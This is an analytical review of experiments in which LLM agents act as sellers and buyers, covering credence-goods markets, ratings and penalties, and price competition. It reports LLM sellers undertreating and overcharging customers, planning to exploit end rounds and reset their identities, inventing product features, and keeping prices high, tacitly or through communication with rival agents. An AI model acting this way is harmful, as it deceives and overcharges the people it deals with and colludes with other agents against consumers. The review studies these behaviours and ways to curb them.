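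The prospect of later profits can't explain the efficiency-seeking sellers' losses in the single-round markets, and it doesn't fit the sixteen-round markets well either. No seller could leave those markets, and a seller without customers lost nothing by waiting, so it could undercut the others as soon as they raised their prices. Sellers also lost 0.815 per round when buyers couldn't recognise them, which made it impossible to build up loyal customers. They lost more when buyers could recognise them, but they hadn't recovered that loss by the end and the difference in income between the two conditions wasn't significant, so this is weak evidence that they were investing in loyalty.

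A market where sellers can go bankrupt would be a better place to look for predatory pricing. In Vending-Bench Arena, competing agents run vending machines at the same location, and Andon Labs reports that price wars break out. After four games between the three newest models, however, Andon Labs found average balances of $10,530 for GPT-6 Sol, $8,094 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. Each model made less money than it did running a machine alone, but on average all three finished far above the $500 they started with.

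## Repeated dealings, reputation and the comparison with human markets

A seller that trades only once can't learn that its prices drove everyone away, so Erlei and Meub also ran markets in which the same four sellers and four buyers, all GPT-5.1, met for sixteen rounds. They tested two rules (none and verifiability) with each of the four objective prompts, both with and without buyers being able to recognise the sellers. This gave 16 conditions, with 15 markets each. They left out liability because it had already brought every buyer into the market in a single round.

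The prompt gave the number of rounds, and before each decision an agent saw a log of its own past choices and results. In markets where buyers could recognise sellers, the sellers kept the names Player A1 to Player A4 throughout. In the other markets, the labels had no numbers and the sellers' order changed at random, so a buyer couldn't tell which seller had left its problem unsolved.

### Prices fall, but cheating continues

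With no rule and self-interested sellers, almost no buyers entered at first. The sellers soon cut their prices, and Erlei and Meub report that almost all buyers entered from round 4 onward. This fits the markets with recognisable sellers well. In the other markets, an average of only 67% of buyers entered over the sixteen rounds, so the average from round 4 onward was at most 82%.

Lower prices didn't come with better treatment. The sellers undertreated every big problem and billed for the expensive treatment at least 95% of the time. Buyers paid 3.95 on average when they couldn't recognise sellers and 4.11 when they could. At these prices, a cheated buyer expects to earn only about 1, less than it would get by staying out.

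Theory predicts a high price of 3, partly because wary buyers refuse to pay more. The GPT-5.1 buyers did pay more, so only competition among the sellers could have pushed the price down further. If all four sellers charge 4 and cheat, each earns 2 on average, while one that cuts its price to 3 attracts all four buyers and earns 4. But the sellers without customers were asking more than 6 on average, so the cheapest seller seldom faced much pressure to cut its price.

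### What changed when buyers could recognise sellers

Being able to recognise sellers seemed to hurt buyers in one case and help them in another. With self-interested sellers and no rule, the four buyers earned a total of 160 over sixteen rounds when they couldn't recognise sellers and 55 when they could. Staying out of the market would have earned them 102. With default sellers, the total income of buyers and sellers rose from 234 to 322 when buyers could recognise sellers, and almost all the gain went to the buyers.

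Much of both differences may be due to luck. The clearest sign is the total income with default sellers under verifiability, which was 129 without recognition and 242 with it. In both versions, at least 98% of buyers entered and the sellers undertreated at least 99% of big problems. Prices only move money between buyers and sellers, so the totals could differ this much only if the buyers had different problems. The cheap treatment creates a surplus of 8 when the problem is small and loses 2 when it is big, so the totals imply that about 60% of problems were big without recognition and 42% with it.

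By the same calculation, in the markets with no rule, about 37% of default sellers' customers had big problems without recognition and about 27% with it. For self-interested sellers, the shares were about 31% and 53%. Erlei and Meub don't report these shares, but their regressions support the low figures for default sellers. The undertreatment regressions include a seller's round only if at least one buyer had a big problem. If big and small problems were equally likely, about 1,800 of the default sellers' 1,920 rounds should have qualified, but only 1,464 did. For self-interested sellers, 1,776 rounds qualified, which is close to the expected number, so the estimates for them are less certain.

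This table shows what the agents would have earned from the same choices if half of the customers had had big problems.

| Sellers and rule | Whose income | Reported: not recognisable | Reported: recognisable | Adjusted: not recognisable | Adjusted: recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested, no rule | Buyers | 160 | 55 | 79 | 67 |
| Default, no rule | Everyone | 234 | 322 | 172 | 203 |
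| Default, verifiability | Everyone | 129 | 242 | 191 | 193 |

On these figures, buyers lost money dealing with self-interested sellers whether or not they could recognise them. Recognition still helped in the default markets with no rule, but by about 31 instead of 88. Buyers entered those markets 88% of the time instead of 77%, and the sellers undertreated 87% of big problems instead of nearly all of them.

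The fairness-seeking and efficiency-seeking sellers attracted buyers from the first round. When buyers could recognise fairness-seeking sellers and there was no rule, they entered even at {6,8}, a price pair that had kept every buyer away in the single-round markets with verifiability. Erlei and Meub see this as exploration, which makes sense, since a buyer with fifteen rounds left can take the risk of finding out whether a seller is honest. Under both prompts, total income with no rule was around 340 to 355 out of a possible 384, although the efficiency-seeking sellers lost money. Recognition mainly helped the fairness-seeking sellers, who could charge about 1 more per customer.

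### Why cheating goes unpunished

Erlei and Meub conclude that repeated dealings barely restrain dishonest sellers "because LLM consumers do not enforce it". If a buyer always goes to the cheapest seller, whatever happened last time, a seller that undertreats this buyer saves 4 and loses nothing later, so cheating is profitable in round 1 just as it is in round 16.

The buyers went for the lowest price, which made it harder for any seller to be honest. To enforce honesty, they would have had to leave a seller who cheated them, even if it was the cheapest, and pay about 5, so that an honest seller made a profit and had a reason to keep the customer. Even at that price, an honest seller would have left them much better off than a cheat who charged 4.

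The buyers had no honest seller to choose. All four self-interested sellers were the same model with the same prompt, and they all cheated. Switching sellers wouldn't have helped, so a buyer's only good options were to stay out or wait for a price of 3. Buyers also had little evidence about a seller's honesty, because the cheap treatment solves a small problem whether or not the seller is honest. These markets therefore show that LLM buyers enter at a loss, but not whether they would stay loyal to an honest seller. To test that, an experimenter could give one of the four sellers an honest objective and have all of them charge 5.

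In simpler games, LLM agents do retaliate. *CoopEval* (2026) tested them in social dilemmas, where each player gains by defecting at the others' expense. The agents defected 80 to 100% of the time against a player that had defected in the previous round. But information about a player's past supported cooperation less well than repeated play did. The agents also seem worse at rewarding good behaviour than at punishing defection, since they cooperated less with a player that had just cooperated than with one that had no history.

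### Public ratings and penalties

Erlei and Meub's buyers could rely only on their own experience. Online marketplaces also use ratings to show buyers how a seller has treated others. Lei and colleagues included ratings in their GPT-4o market and asked the sellers about their plans before they acted. Every seller planned to exploit the end of the game, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it, and about 63% showed an intention to start again under a new identity. Human sellers do something similar. A study that Lei and colleagues cite found that negative feedback on eBay rises by 44% before a seller leaves. Despite their plans, the GPT-4o sellers made most of their sales honestly.

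The deposit scheme in the same market works in the last round too, because the penalty doesn't depend on future sales. It worked less well when Lei and colleagues told the sellers they were in a price war. Buyers then made an average of 8 purchases per run based on false claims, compared with 9.8 with only ratings.

Newer models have also faced dishonest sellers in a market with public ratings. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) had twelve LLM sellers offer used cars to twelve LLM buyers for 50 rounds. Some of the sellers belonged to a single fraudster, who advertised poor cars as good and replaced any identity whose rating fell below 0.3. The fraudulent sellers' ratings dropped to between 0.4 and 0.5, while honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings. Karten and colleagues write that ordinary buyers didn't systematically use this difference in ratings.

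Their sales figures are more encouraging. When three of the twelve sellers were fraudulent, those three received less than 5% of revenue, and when nine were, the nine received 10 to 17%. The buyers, which ran on Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, must have avoided many bad offers, perhaps because of the descriptions or their own past losses. When half the sellers were fraudulent, prompting Gemini buyers to compare price, description and rating cut the fraudulent share of revenue by a further 30% or so.

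Sellers don't always connect lower sales with their own dishonesty. Yang and colleagues designed a rating that falls only when complaints exceed the number an honest seller would get by mistake. Explaining this rule in the prompt wasn't enough to make LLM merchants reconsider their false claims, but they made far fewer when the software also sent them a short note after each fall in their rating, telling them to watch their sales and rethink what might have hurt them. Merchants whose ratings couldn't fall kept inventing product features. Erlei and Meub's sellers got no such note, and they had little reason to reconsider their behavior because their customers kept coming back.

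### Verifiability protects buyers' money more than their health

Under verifiability, theory predicts prices of {3,7}, honest treatment and a total income of 384 over sixteen rounds. In the markets with default or self-interested sellers, reported totals ranged from 129 to 242, but all would have been about 190 if half of the problems had been big. With the same adjustment, totals in the markets with no rule would have been 162 to 203, so verifiability made little difference to total income.

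The main reason is that sellers' prices still favoured the cheap treatment. When buyers couldn't recognise them, the self-interested sellers with customers charged an average of 2.71 for the cheap treatment and 4.79 for the expensive one. They made a small profit on the first and would have lost more than 1 on the second, so they undertreated nearly every big problem. In the single-round markets, the same model with the same objective had set equal markups, a sign of honesty that buyers ignored. Competition over sixteen rounds lowered its prices and made the markups unequal.

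Buyers did benefit from the ban on overcharging. They still got the cheap treatment, but now paid the cheap price for it, an average of 2.67 instead of 3.95. An offer at that price is worth 5 − 2.67 = 2.33, so entering the market was better than staying out.

Verifiability also made fairness more profitable than self-interest. Fairness-seeking sellers earned 0.85 per round when buyers couldn't recognise them and 1.15 when they could, while self-interested sellers earned 0.54 and 0.85. The fair sellers charged about twice as much and treated nearly all big problems properly, though they also gave the expensive treatment to 30 to 40% of buyers with small problems. All four sellers in a market had the same objective, so these results don't show whether a single firm would profit from deploying a fair agent. It might lose its customers to three cheaper, selfish sellers.

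### The same market with people

The human experiment by Dulleck and colleagues involved 936 students in 16 versions of the market. Four of these versions, each with 48 participants in six groups of eight, match the LLM markets. The next table compares the markets with no rule and unrecognisable sellers.

| Sellers | Buyers who entered | Price paid | Big problems undertreated | Overcharging | Customers per active seller |
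|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 5.35 | 73% | 79% | 1.5 |
| Default LLM | 77% | 4.66 | 100% | 62% | 3.0 |
| Self-interested LLM | 67% | 3.95 | 100% | 99% | 3.2 |
| Fairness-seeking LLM | 100% | 4.37 | 2% | 4% | 3.9 |
| Efficiency-seeking LLM | 100% | 3.43 | 6% | 7% | 3.5 |

Human buyers spread out over more sellers than LLM buyers did. In all four matching versions, human sellers with any customers had about 1.6 each, compared with 2.5 to 4 in the LLM markets. When there was no rule and buyers couldn't recognise sellers, only 68% of human purchases were from a seller with the lowest dear price, which is the price a wary buyer should look at. Four copies of one model see the same offers and tend to choose the same seller. This helps explain the lower prices in the LLM markets, because an LLM seller that isn't the cheapest gets almost no customers.

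The human sellers also differed from one another. In the version with no rule and one randomly assigned seller per buyer, 27% of sellers gave the right treatment in all sixteen rounds, while others cheated every time. Among LLM sellers with the same prompt, either nearly all cheated or nearly all were honest. This matters for reputation because remembering which sellers cheated helps a buyer only if some other seller is honest.

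Human buyers reacted to cheating more than the GPT-5.1 buyers did, but they too made the mistake of entering markets full of cheats. When each buyer met one seller at random and there was no liability, human buyers traded 57% of the time after a successful treatment and 32% after an undertreatment. In the competitive markets with no rule, they earned an average of 1.21 per round when they couldn't recognise sellers and 0.94 when they could, both less than the 1.6 they would have earned by staying out.

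Being able to recognise sellers raised human participation from 73% to 85% in markets with no rule, but it had no significant effect on efficiency. Based on the markets with one assigned seller, Dulleck and colleagues suspect that this ability can make buyers too trusting.

Verifiability strongly improves human markets only when buyers can choose among sellers, so Erlei and Meub's claim that it does so consistently is too broad. When each buyer met one assigned seller, efficiency was 18% with no rule and 16% with verifiability, and Dulleck and colleagues conclude that verifiability has at best a minor effect. Liability raised efficiency to 84% in the same setting.

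With no rule, human sellers earned more per round than their buyers, 2.36 compared with 1.21. Erlei and Meub report that buyers earned more than sellers in most LLM markets. This is certainly true where sellers sought fairness or efficiency, since buyers there got nearly all of the gains. With default or self-interested sellers and no rule, however, the buyers' reported income depends heavily on how many buyers had big problems. If half had, these sellers would also have earned more than their buyers, though only slightly more in one case.

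### Why the efficiency figures don't match

The published efficiency figures for people and LLM agents aren't comparable, because they come from different formulas. Let *J* be the average income of a seller plus that of a buyer in one round. At best, *J* is 6. If nobody trades, it is 1.6 in the LLM markets, where only buyers have an outside option, and 3.2 in the human markets, where sellers have one as well. Efficiency is the share of the possible improvement over no trade:

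LLM markets: (*J* − 1.6) / 4.4

Human markets: (*J* − 3.2) / 2.8

When there is no rule and buyers cannot recognise sellers, *J* is 3.57 for people and 3.65 for default LLM agents, a difference of 2%. The published efficiencies differ much more, at 0.13 for people and 0.47 for the LLM agents.

The human sellers' income includes 1.6 for each buyer who stayed out, so using the LLM formula for both humans and LLMs doesn't make the figures fully comparable. In this version 27% of buyers stayed out, which added 0.43 to the average seller's income. Without that amount, *J* is 3.14 and human efficiency is 0.35. The last column of the table also corrects the LLM figures for the uneven mix of problems. The human figures don't need this correction, because buyers' incomes imply that 48 to 53% of their problems were big.

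| Market | People, published | People, LLM formula | Default LLM, published | Default LLM, half of problems big |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, not recognisable | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| No rule, recognisable | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Verifiability, not recognisable | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Verifiability, recognisable | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

On the corrected figures, human markets did better in all four versions than markets with default LLM sellers or with self-interested ones (0.21 to 0.32). Erlei and Meub had concluded that LLM markets often beat human ones when there is no rule, but that result depends on both the formula and the mix of problems. The correction for the mix is estimated from averages, so the full data could confirm or overturn it.

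Participation, prices, cheating rates and the number of customers per seller don't depend on either formula, so they can be compared directly. The human sellers' outside option probably explains little of the price gap, since it barely changes the predicted prices.

The markets with fairness-seeking or efficiency-seeking LLM sellers remain much more efficient than the human ones, with efficiencies of 0.75 to 0.95. But nobody told the students to care about fairness or the joint payoff, and a human market might also have done better if every seller had received such an instruction.

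## Competition between LLM sellers over many periods

In the sixteen-round markets for expert services, self-interested LLM sellers soon cut their prices. In many experiments with ordinary products, LLM sellers have instead kept prices high for hundreds of periods. These experiments use a formula instead of buyer agents to determine how much each seller sells, so the sellers have nobody to deceive and compete only on price or, in some versions, on quantity.

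### Two benchmark prices

Fish and colleagues had two sellers compete for 300 periods, with a cost of 1 per unit. They used a formula called logit demand, which gives each product a weight that rises as its price falls:

weight = e^((2 − price) / 0.25)

A seller's sales are 100 times its own weight, divided by the sum of both weights plus 1. The 1 represents the option of buying nothing. The 2 reflects the quality of the products, and the 0.25 reflects how different they are. If the 0.25 were smaller, buyers would switch more readily to the cheaper product.

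To find the equilibrium, write *s* for the share of the 100 potential customers who buy from seller A. A slightly higher price earns A more from each of them but drives some away. The two effects balance when

A's price − 1 = 0.25 / (1 − *s*).

If both sellers charge 1.473, each product has a weight of 8.23, so *s* is 8.23 / 17.46 = 0.471. The right-hand side is then 0.25 / 0.529 = 0.473, which equals A's markup. The same holds for B, so neither seller can gain by changing its price, and the single-period equilibrium price is about 1.47.

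A monopolist that owned both products would lose only the customers who stop buying, since customers who switch between the products still buy from it. Its best markup is therefore 0.25 divided by the share of people who buy nothing. The joint-monopoly price is about 1.925, where that share is 27% and the markup is 0.25 / 0.27, or about 0.925.

| A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
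| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

The last row shows A's best reply to a rival who charges the monopoly price. Undercutting earns A an extra 7.4 in that period. But if B responds by charging 1.47 from then on, A earns about 11.5 less in every later period than if it had stayed at 1.92. Staying at 1.92 is better if A values next period's profit at 39% or more of today's. This is the folk theorem applied to the logit market, so a price of 1.92 between patient sellers doesn't contradict economic theory. The theory is easier to test by changing the conditions, because high prices should be harder to sustain when a seller cares little about the future, can't see its rival's prices or has more rivals.

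### What GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 charged

Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024 with a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so its results are now mostly of historical interest. They chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the most profitable price when it was the only seller.

The agents received one of two prompts, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. The profit prompt also included an instruction not to take actions that undermine profitability. The undercutting prompt included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually sells more, and it allowed risky experiments. Over the last 50 periods, prices were above 1.47 with both prompts. The average was 1.69 with the undercutting prompt and substantially higher with the profit prompt, where prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly level.

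GPT-4 already had the information in the undercutting prompt. When Fish and colleagues asked new agents whether pricing below the competitor would increase sales, agents with either prompt answered yes in all 20 trials. The undercutting sentence must have changed which considerations influenced the agents' decisions.

When sellers with the two prompts competed, the one with the profit prompt charged more and earned less. A high-price agent therefore did well only if its rival was just as unlikely to undercut.

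In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using only the profit prompt. In 21 markets the average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, so a model released two years after the first experiment still priced well above equilibrium. Two sellers who both charge 1.79 would earn 32.5 each, but the average profit was only 27.2. Some sellers must have charged very different prices from their rivals, or priced so far above the monopoly level that they drove customers away.

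The prompt's wording also affects prices with other models, but the price levels differ. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested both prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit prompt again led to higher prices, with 76% of markets ending above 1.47, but only about 5% ending above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below 1.47.

### Do the sellers fear a price war?

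Fish and colleagues searched the GPT-4 agents' written plans for mentions of a price war and found 239 in more than 88,000 sentences, nearly all about avoiding one. They also returned markets to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about either avoiding a price war or undercutting. The first raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, and the second lowered it by 0.038. Both replacements erased the agent's other notes, so their loss can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

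These effects are small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the equilibrium and monopoly prices. They might add up over many periods, since each price enters the rival's log, but the experiment measured only the next price.

The agents also reacted to each other's prices. With the profit prompt, when a rival cut its price by 0.10, an agent cut its own by about 0.01 in the next period, and about half of any change carried over to the period after that. With the undercutting prompt, the reaction was a fifth as strong and faded faster. Fish and colleagues interpret this as a pattern of reward and punishment that was stronger where prices were higher.

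Punishment this mild wouldn't deter a profit-maximizing rival from cutting its price. Suppose A cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.66 and keeps it there, and B reacts at the measured rate. B's price eventually falls by only about 0.05, and A earns about 39 per period instead of 34. The measured rate is an average over mostly ordinary price changes, so B might react more strongly to such a large cut. Still, the regression provides no evidence that GPT-4 enforced the high price in the way the theory requires.

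### Do prices respond to conditions as theory says?

Keppo and colleagues tested this in the same logit market with a small open version of DeepSeek-R1. They told patient sellers to value next period's profit at 95% of today's, and short-sighted sellers to ignore the future. In another condition, both sellers were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices. A market ended when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. Keppo and colleagues ran ten markets per condition, then five per condition with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

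| Sellers | DeepSeek-R1, average price | Compared with 1.47 | GPT-5-mini, average price | Compared with 1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | +22% | 2.31 | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | +10% | 2.00 | +36% |
| Both patient, unequal data | 1.58 | +7% | 2.09 | +42% |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% | 1.05 | −29% |

Prices set by DeepSeek-R1 agents change in the predicted directions. When neither seller cares about the future, the prices almost exactly match the prediction, which shows that the agents could find the equilibrium without being told the demand formula.

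The market with one patient seller fits the theory less well. A seller that ignores the future has no reason to pass up a profitable price cut, so the high price should collapse completely, but it fell by only about half. In one typical market, the patient seller charged about 1.65 and the short-sighted seller charged 1.60, above its best reply of 1.55. This mistake cost the short-sighted seller less than 1% of its profit. Profit barely changes near the best price, so an agent that learns from its own results has little to guide it to the exact optimum.

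When only one seller could see its rival's prices, the other settled at 1.60 in a typical market and ignored the better-informed seller's attempts to raise the price. The better-informed seller then gave up and undercut it at 1.55. This fits the theory that high prices depend on sellers being able to notice a cut, although the less-informed seller could still have inferred one if its own sales fell while its price stayed the same.

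GPT-5-mini's prices also change in the right directions, but their levels are badly off. Two sellers who charge 2.31 earn about 24 each, hardly more than the 22.3 they would earn in equilibrium, because so many customers stop buying. The short-sighted sellers charged too little. At 1.05 they earned about 2.3 each, and either could have more than tripled this by raising its own price to 1.33. They were told to care only about present profit, which the higher price would have increased, so they evidently didn't understand their market.

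### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient DeepSeek-R1 sellers. Prices were 36%, 11% and 3% above the two-seller equilibrium of 1.47, which they used as the benchmark for all three markets. But the equilibrium price falls as sellers enter, so these figures understate how far prices were above equilibrium. The next table gives the correct benchmark for each market, calculated with the same demand formula.

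| Sellers | Equilibrium price | Joint-monopoly price | Price the agents reached | Above equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price of 2.00, though they may have settled on it because it is a round number. Five sellers didn't reach a stable price in 1,000 periods, and the 1.51 is the lowest of their five prices in the last period, so the average was probably higher. Keppo and colleagues conclude that adding sellers eventually eliminates the high prices, but the corrected figures suggest that it only lowers them and that even five sellers were not yet competing fully.

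In theory, prices don't have to fall here. With two sellers, each must value next period's profit at 39% or more of today's to sustain the monopoly price. With five, the minimum is about 62%, still far below the 95% in the prompt. So five patient sellers could have charged 2.10, and they probably didn't because they failed to coordinate. Human sellers have similar trouble in larger groups.

### Identical products

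In the logit market, a seller who charges a little more than its rival loses only some of its customers. Bichler and colleagues instead used a market where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. A unit costs 0.10, there are 1,000 customers, and none pays more than 0.36. Sellers set prices in steps of 0.013, so the equilibrium prices for two sellers are 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126.

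Gemini 3 Flash plays the seller in two ways. A "log seller" receives the raw record of the last 100 periods, including its rival's prices, and sets one price every period, much like the agents in the GPT-4 experiment. A "summary seller" receives a table of how its own prices have performed, with no information about its rival, and assigns a probability to each of the 21 possible prices. The software then draws prices at random from those probabilities for the next 25 or 50 periods, which makes the summary seller far cheaper to run.

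Consumers kept only 15% of the gains from trade when two log sellers competed (an implied average price of about 0.32), but 95% when two summary sellers competed (about 0.11).

Summaries push prices down because they make slightly undercutting the rival look more profitable. Suppose both sellers usually charge 0.295 and split the customers. A seller's table shows about 500 sales and a profit of 97.5 at that price. If the seller has occasionally charged 0.282, the table shows 1,000 sales and a profit of 182 at that lower price. The seller then gives 0.282 a higher probability, and its rival does the same. Once both usually charge 0.282, a seller charging 0.295 rarely sells anything, and the next lower price looks more profitable for the same reason. Bichler and colleagues could imitate the sellers that received summaries with a simple rule that favours recently profitable prices, tends to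 avoid prices above the usual one, and adjusts slowly.

A log seller has the same opportunity, but it also sees how its rival's price moves over time. In their notes, log sellers often write about avoiding price wars and restoring a high price, and they sometimes turn down a profitable price cut because the rival might respond. Such concerns about the rival appeared in 94% of their notes, compared with 34% of the summary sellers' notes.

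The two kinds of seller differ in several ways at once, so Bichler and colleagues changed the features separately in the logit market. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price removed roughly half of the increase over the equilibrium price, and so did replacing the raw log with a summary. With all the changes together, only 13% of the increase remained. The information the agent sees therefore matters more than the form of its answer. These percentages are imprecise, since each variant ran only five times and the runs with less information varied widely.

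Hiding prices isn't a reliable remedy either. In one market, a log seller faced a seller that saw only summaries of its own results but chose new probabilities every period. The log seller kept returning to a high price, and the second seller raised its prices too after its summaries showed that its own high prices were selling. The market price averaged 0.26, more than twice the cost. When the second seller could see its rival's prices, the average over the last 100 periods was 0.356. Each figure comes from a single run.

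### LLM sellers against standard algorithms

Firms already use simpler pricing algorithms, so an LLM seller has to do well against those before anyone will pay for it. Against each of four standard learning algorithms, summary sellers took 71 to 72% of the two firms' combined profit over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting. Algorithms that learn only from their own results spend a long time trying out prices, and in markets without LLMs they needed 100,000 to 10 million periods to settle near cost. The LLM seller finds a profitable price below theirs long before that.

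A log seller also earned 63% of the combined profit against one of these algorithms in a 300-period run. Its advantage disappeared against algorithms that use the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned. One of them stayed just below the log seller's high price and earned 71% of the profit. After about 200 periods, the log seller abandoned its high price, and both prices fell to about 0.19.

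Keppo and colleagues paired a patient DeepSeek-R1 seller with Q-learning, an algorithm that learns the long-run value of each price by trial and error. Two Q-learning sellers can sustain high prices after long training, but the mixed pair's prices never settled within 1,000 periods. The lower of the two prices ended at 1.51 on average if the algorithm had stopped learning and 1.58 if it hadn't. The LLM wrote in its notes about building cooperation through steady prices, but this had no visible effect on the Q-learning seller, which kept jumping between prices.

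### Markets of different models

Two competing shops may well buy pricing software based on different models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put four sellers in the logit market, using the cheapest current models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek with as little reasoning as each allows. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods. In the table, 0% means the equilibrium profit and 100% means the monopoly profit. The equilibrium price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

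| Sellers | Average price | Profit on this scale | Runs with a stable price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

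The outcome depends heavily on which model the sellers use. Four Claude sellers came close to the monopoly profit, so having four sellers doesn't by itself protect buyers. The GPT sellers charged too much and earned less than they would have in equilibrium. Their prices drifted upwards without settling, and their notes contain a rule to keep prices close to the other sellers' but no calculation of profit.

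Mixing models had no consistent effect. Averaged over all the markets, mixed and unmixed groups earned about the same. The market with one seller of each model looks much more competitive than the average market of identical sellers, and Lee calls the difference significant. But this was one of seven such comparisons, and none of them is significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons.

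In markets where the sellers ran on different models, Gemini always opened at 3.00 and settled at a higher price than the others, which charged a few cents less and took more of the customers. DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. A regulator that punished whichever firm had led prices up would often punish one that had gained less than some of its rivals.

### Choosing quantities

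In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the total quantity determines the price. Firms can restrict supply, as a cartel does, or divide the market so that each is the only seller of a product.

In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had LLM agents run two firms that could each produce two goods. The price of each good was 100 minus half the total quantity. One firm could make the first good for 40 and the second for 50, and the other firm had the opposite costs. The market ran for 50 rounds, but the agents weren't told how many there would be.

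In the single-period equilibrium, both firms make both goods, the price is 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444 in total. If each firm makes only the good that costs it less, it can charge the monopoly price of 70 and earn 1,800. Either firm could then gain 200 in the short run by also selling a little of the other good. But if doing so brought back the single-period equilibrium, that firm would earn 356 less in every later round than if both had kept specializing.

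In a typical market with GPT-4.1, the firms divided the goods completely and never returned to a market they had left. Consumers kept 73% of the surplus they would have had in equilibrium, fairly close to the 67% that two monopolists would leave them. The firms divided the goods in the same way when their costs were 49 and 50, so this division doesn't require a large cost advantage. Lin and colleagues tested six models, all now old. Many divided the market, but only a few also restricted production enough to hurt consumers.

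Lin and colleagues think the firms did not return because they understood the threat of retaliation. Inertia could also explain this, since a firm that has stopped making a good gets no new evidence about how much it would earn by making it again. The Cournot experiment by Deshpande and Jacobson fits the first explanation a little better, because prices rose only when the LLM firm faced another LLM.

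### Instructions, damages and new rivals

Changing the wording of a prompt might lower prices as well as raise them. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, without saying how, two patient sellers charged 1.04 instead of 2.31. They overcorrected, since they could have charged 1.47 without colluding and earned about ten times as much. Few firms would volunteer to use such a prompt, and an outsider could hardly check whether they did.

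Other attempts worked less well. In Garra's DeepSeek-V3.1 markets, a warning in the prompt lowered prices, but some remained above equilibrium. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which sellers chose quantities. In that experiment, a prohibition in the prompt had no effect on collusion, but outside enforcement reduced it.

Garra also changed the sellers' incentives in one version by having the software subtract from a seller's profit the damages it could expect to pay for overcharging. The idea comes from a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which a fixed fine has no effect on the price that a cartel eventually charges because the fine is the same for a small overcharge as for a large one. Damages grow with the overcharge, so they give sellers a reason to lower it. In the experiment, the damages brought prices with the profit prompt close to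 the equilibrium, and the difference between the two prompts was no longer significant. A real regulator would find this harder because it would have to know the competitive price to calculate the overcharge.

The strongest measure was adding a third seller that set its prices at random, which pushed the LLM sellers' prices below the equilibrium for a market with such a seller. This is good for customers in the short run, but the LLM sellers were again missing the best price, this time by charging too little.

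### Collusion or a failure to find the equilibrium?

Part of the dispute is about the word "collusion". Fish and colleagues use it broadly, for any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without being designed to. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term because of its meaning in competition law, which Lee notes generally requires an agreement. Sellers who see only each other's prices haven't made an agreement in any ordinary sense. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by Andon Labs in which LLM sellers had ways to communicate besides prices and used them to collude, which is much closer to the legal meaning.

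The sellers may keep prices high because they expect a price cut to lose them more money later than it gains them now, or because they have not discovered that a cut would increase their profits.

The best evidence for the first explanation is that DeepSeek-R1 charged 1.47 when told to ignore the future and 1.80 when told to be patient. If the model can find the equilibrium in this market, not knowing the equilibrium can't explain the higher price. Sellers with equally patient prompts charged less when one of them couldn't see the other's prices, which suggests that the patient prompt didn't raise prices merely by sounding like advice to charge more. The effect of price-war notes on GPT-4 also weakly supports the first explanation.

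For several other models, the second explanation is better. In four of the twenty all-Gemini markets, every seller stayed at 3.00, the price it had happened to post in the first period. Each earned less than half of the equilibrium profit, yet the agents' notes described stable cooperation. Keppo and colleagues treat stable prices above the equilibrium as a sign of genuine collusion. These markets would meet that criterion, even though the sellers would have earned more at the equilibrium price. A successful cartel should raise its members' profits, so profit is a better measure of collusion than price.

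The sellers' reactions also cast doubt on deliberate collusion. After the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude cut their own prices in response to only about one in five new undercuts. If sellers don't respond to undercuts, a high price lasts only until one of them tries a lower price. Algorithms that don't model rivals can also get stuck at high prices. In the market with identical products, two sellers using UCB, a standard method that favours prices that might still prove the most profitable, stayed near the price ceiling.

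A direct test would force one seller to cut its price for a few periods and compare its total profit with what it would have earned otherwise. The high price is a strategy if the cut loses money because the rival retaliates, but if the cut makes money, the sellers were overlooking a profitable change. Bichler and colleagues say such a test is still needed to establish whether the patterns in their markets are equilibria.

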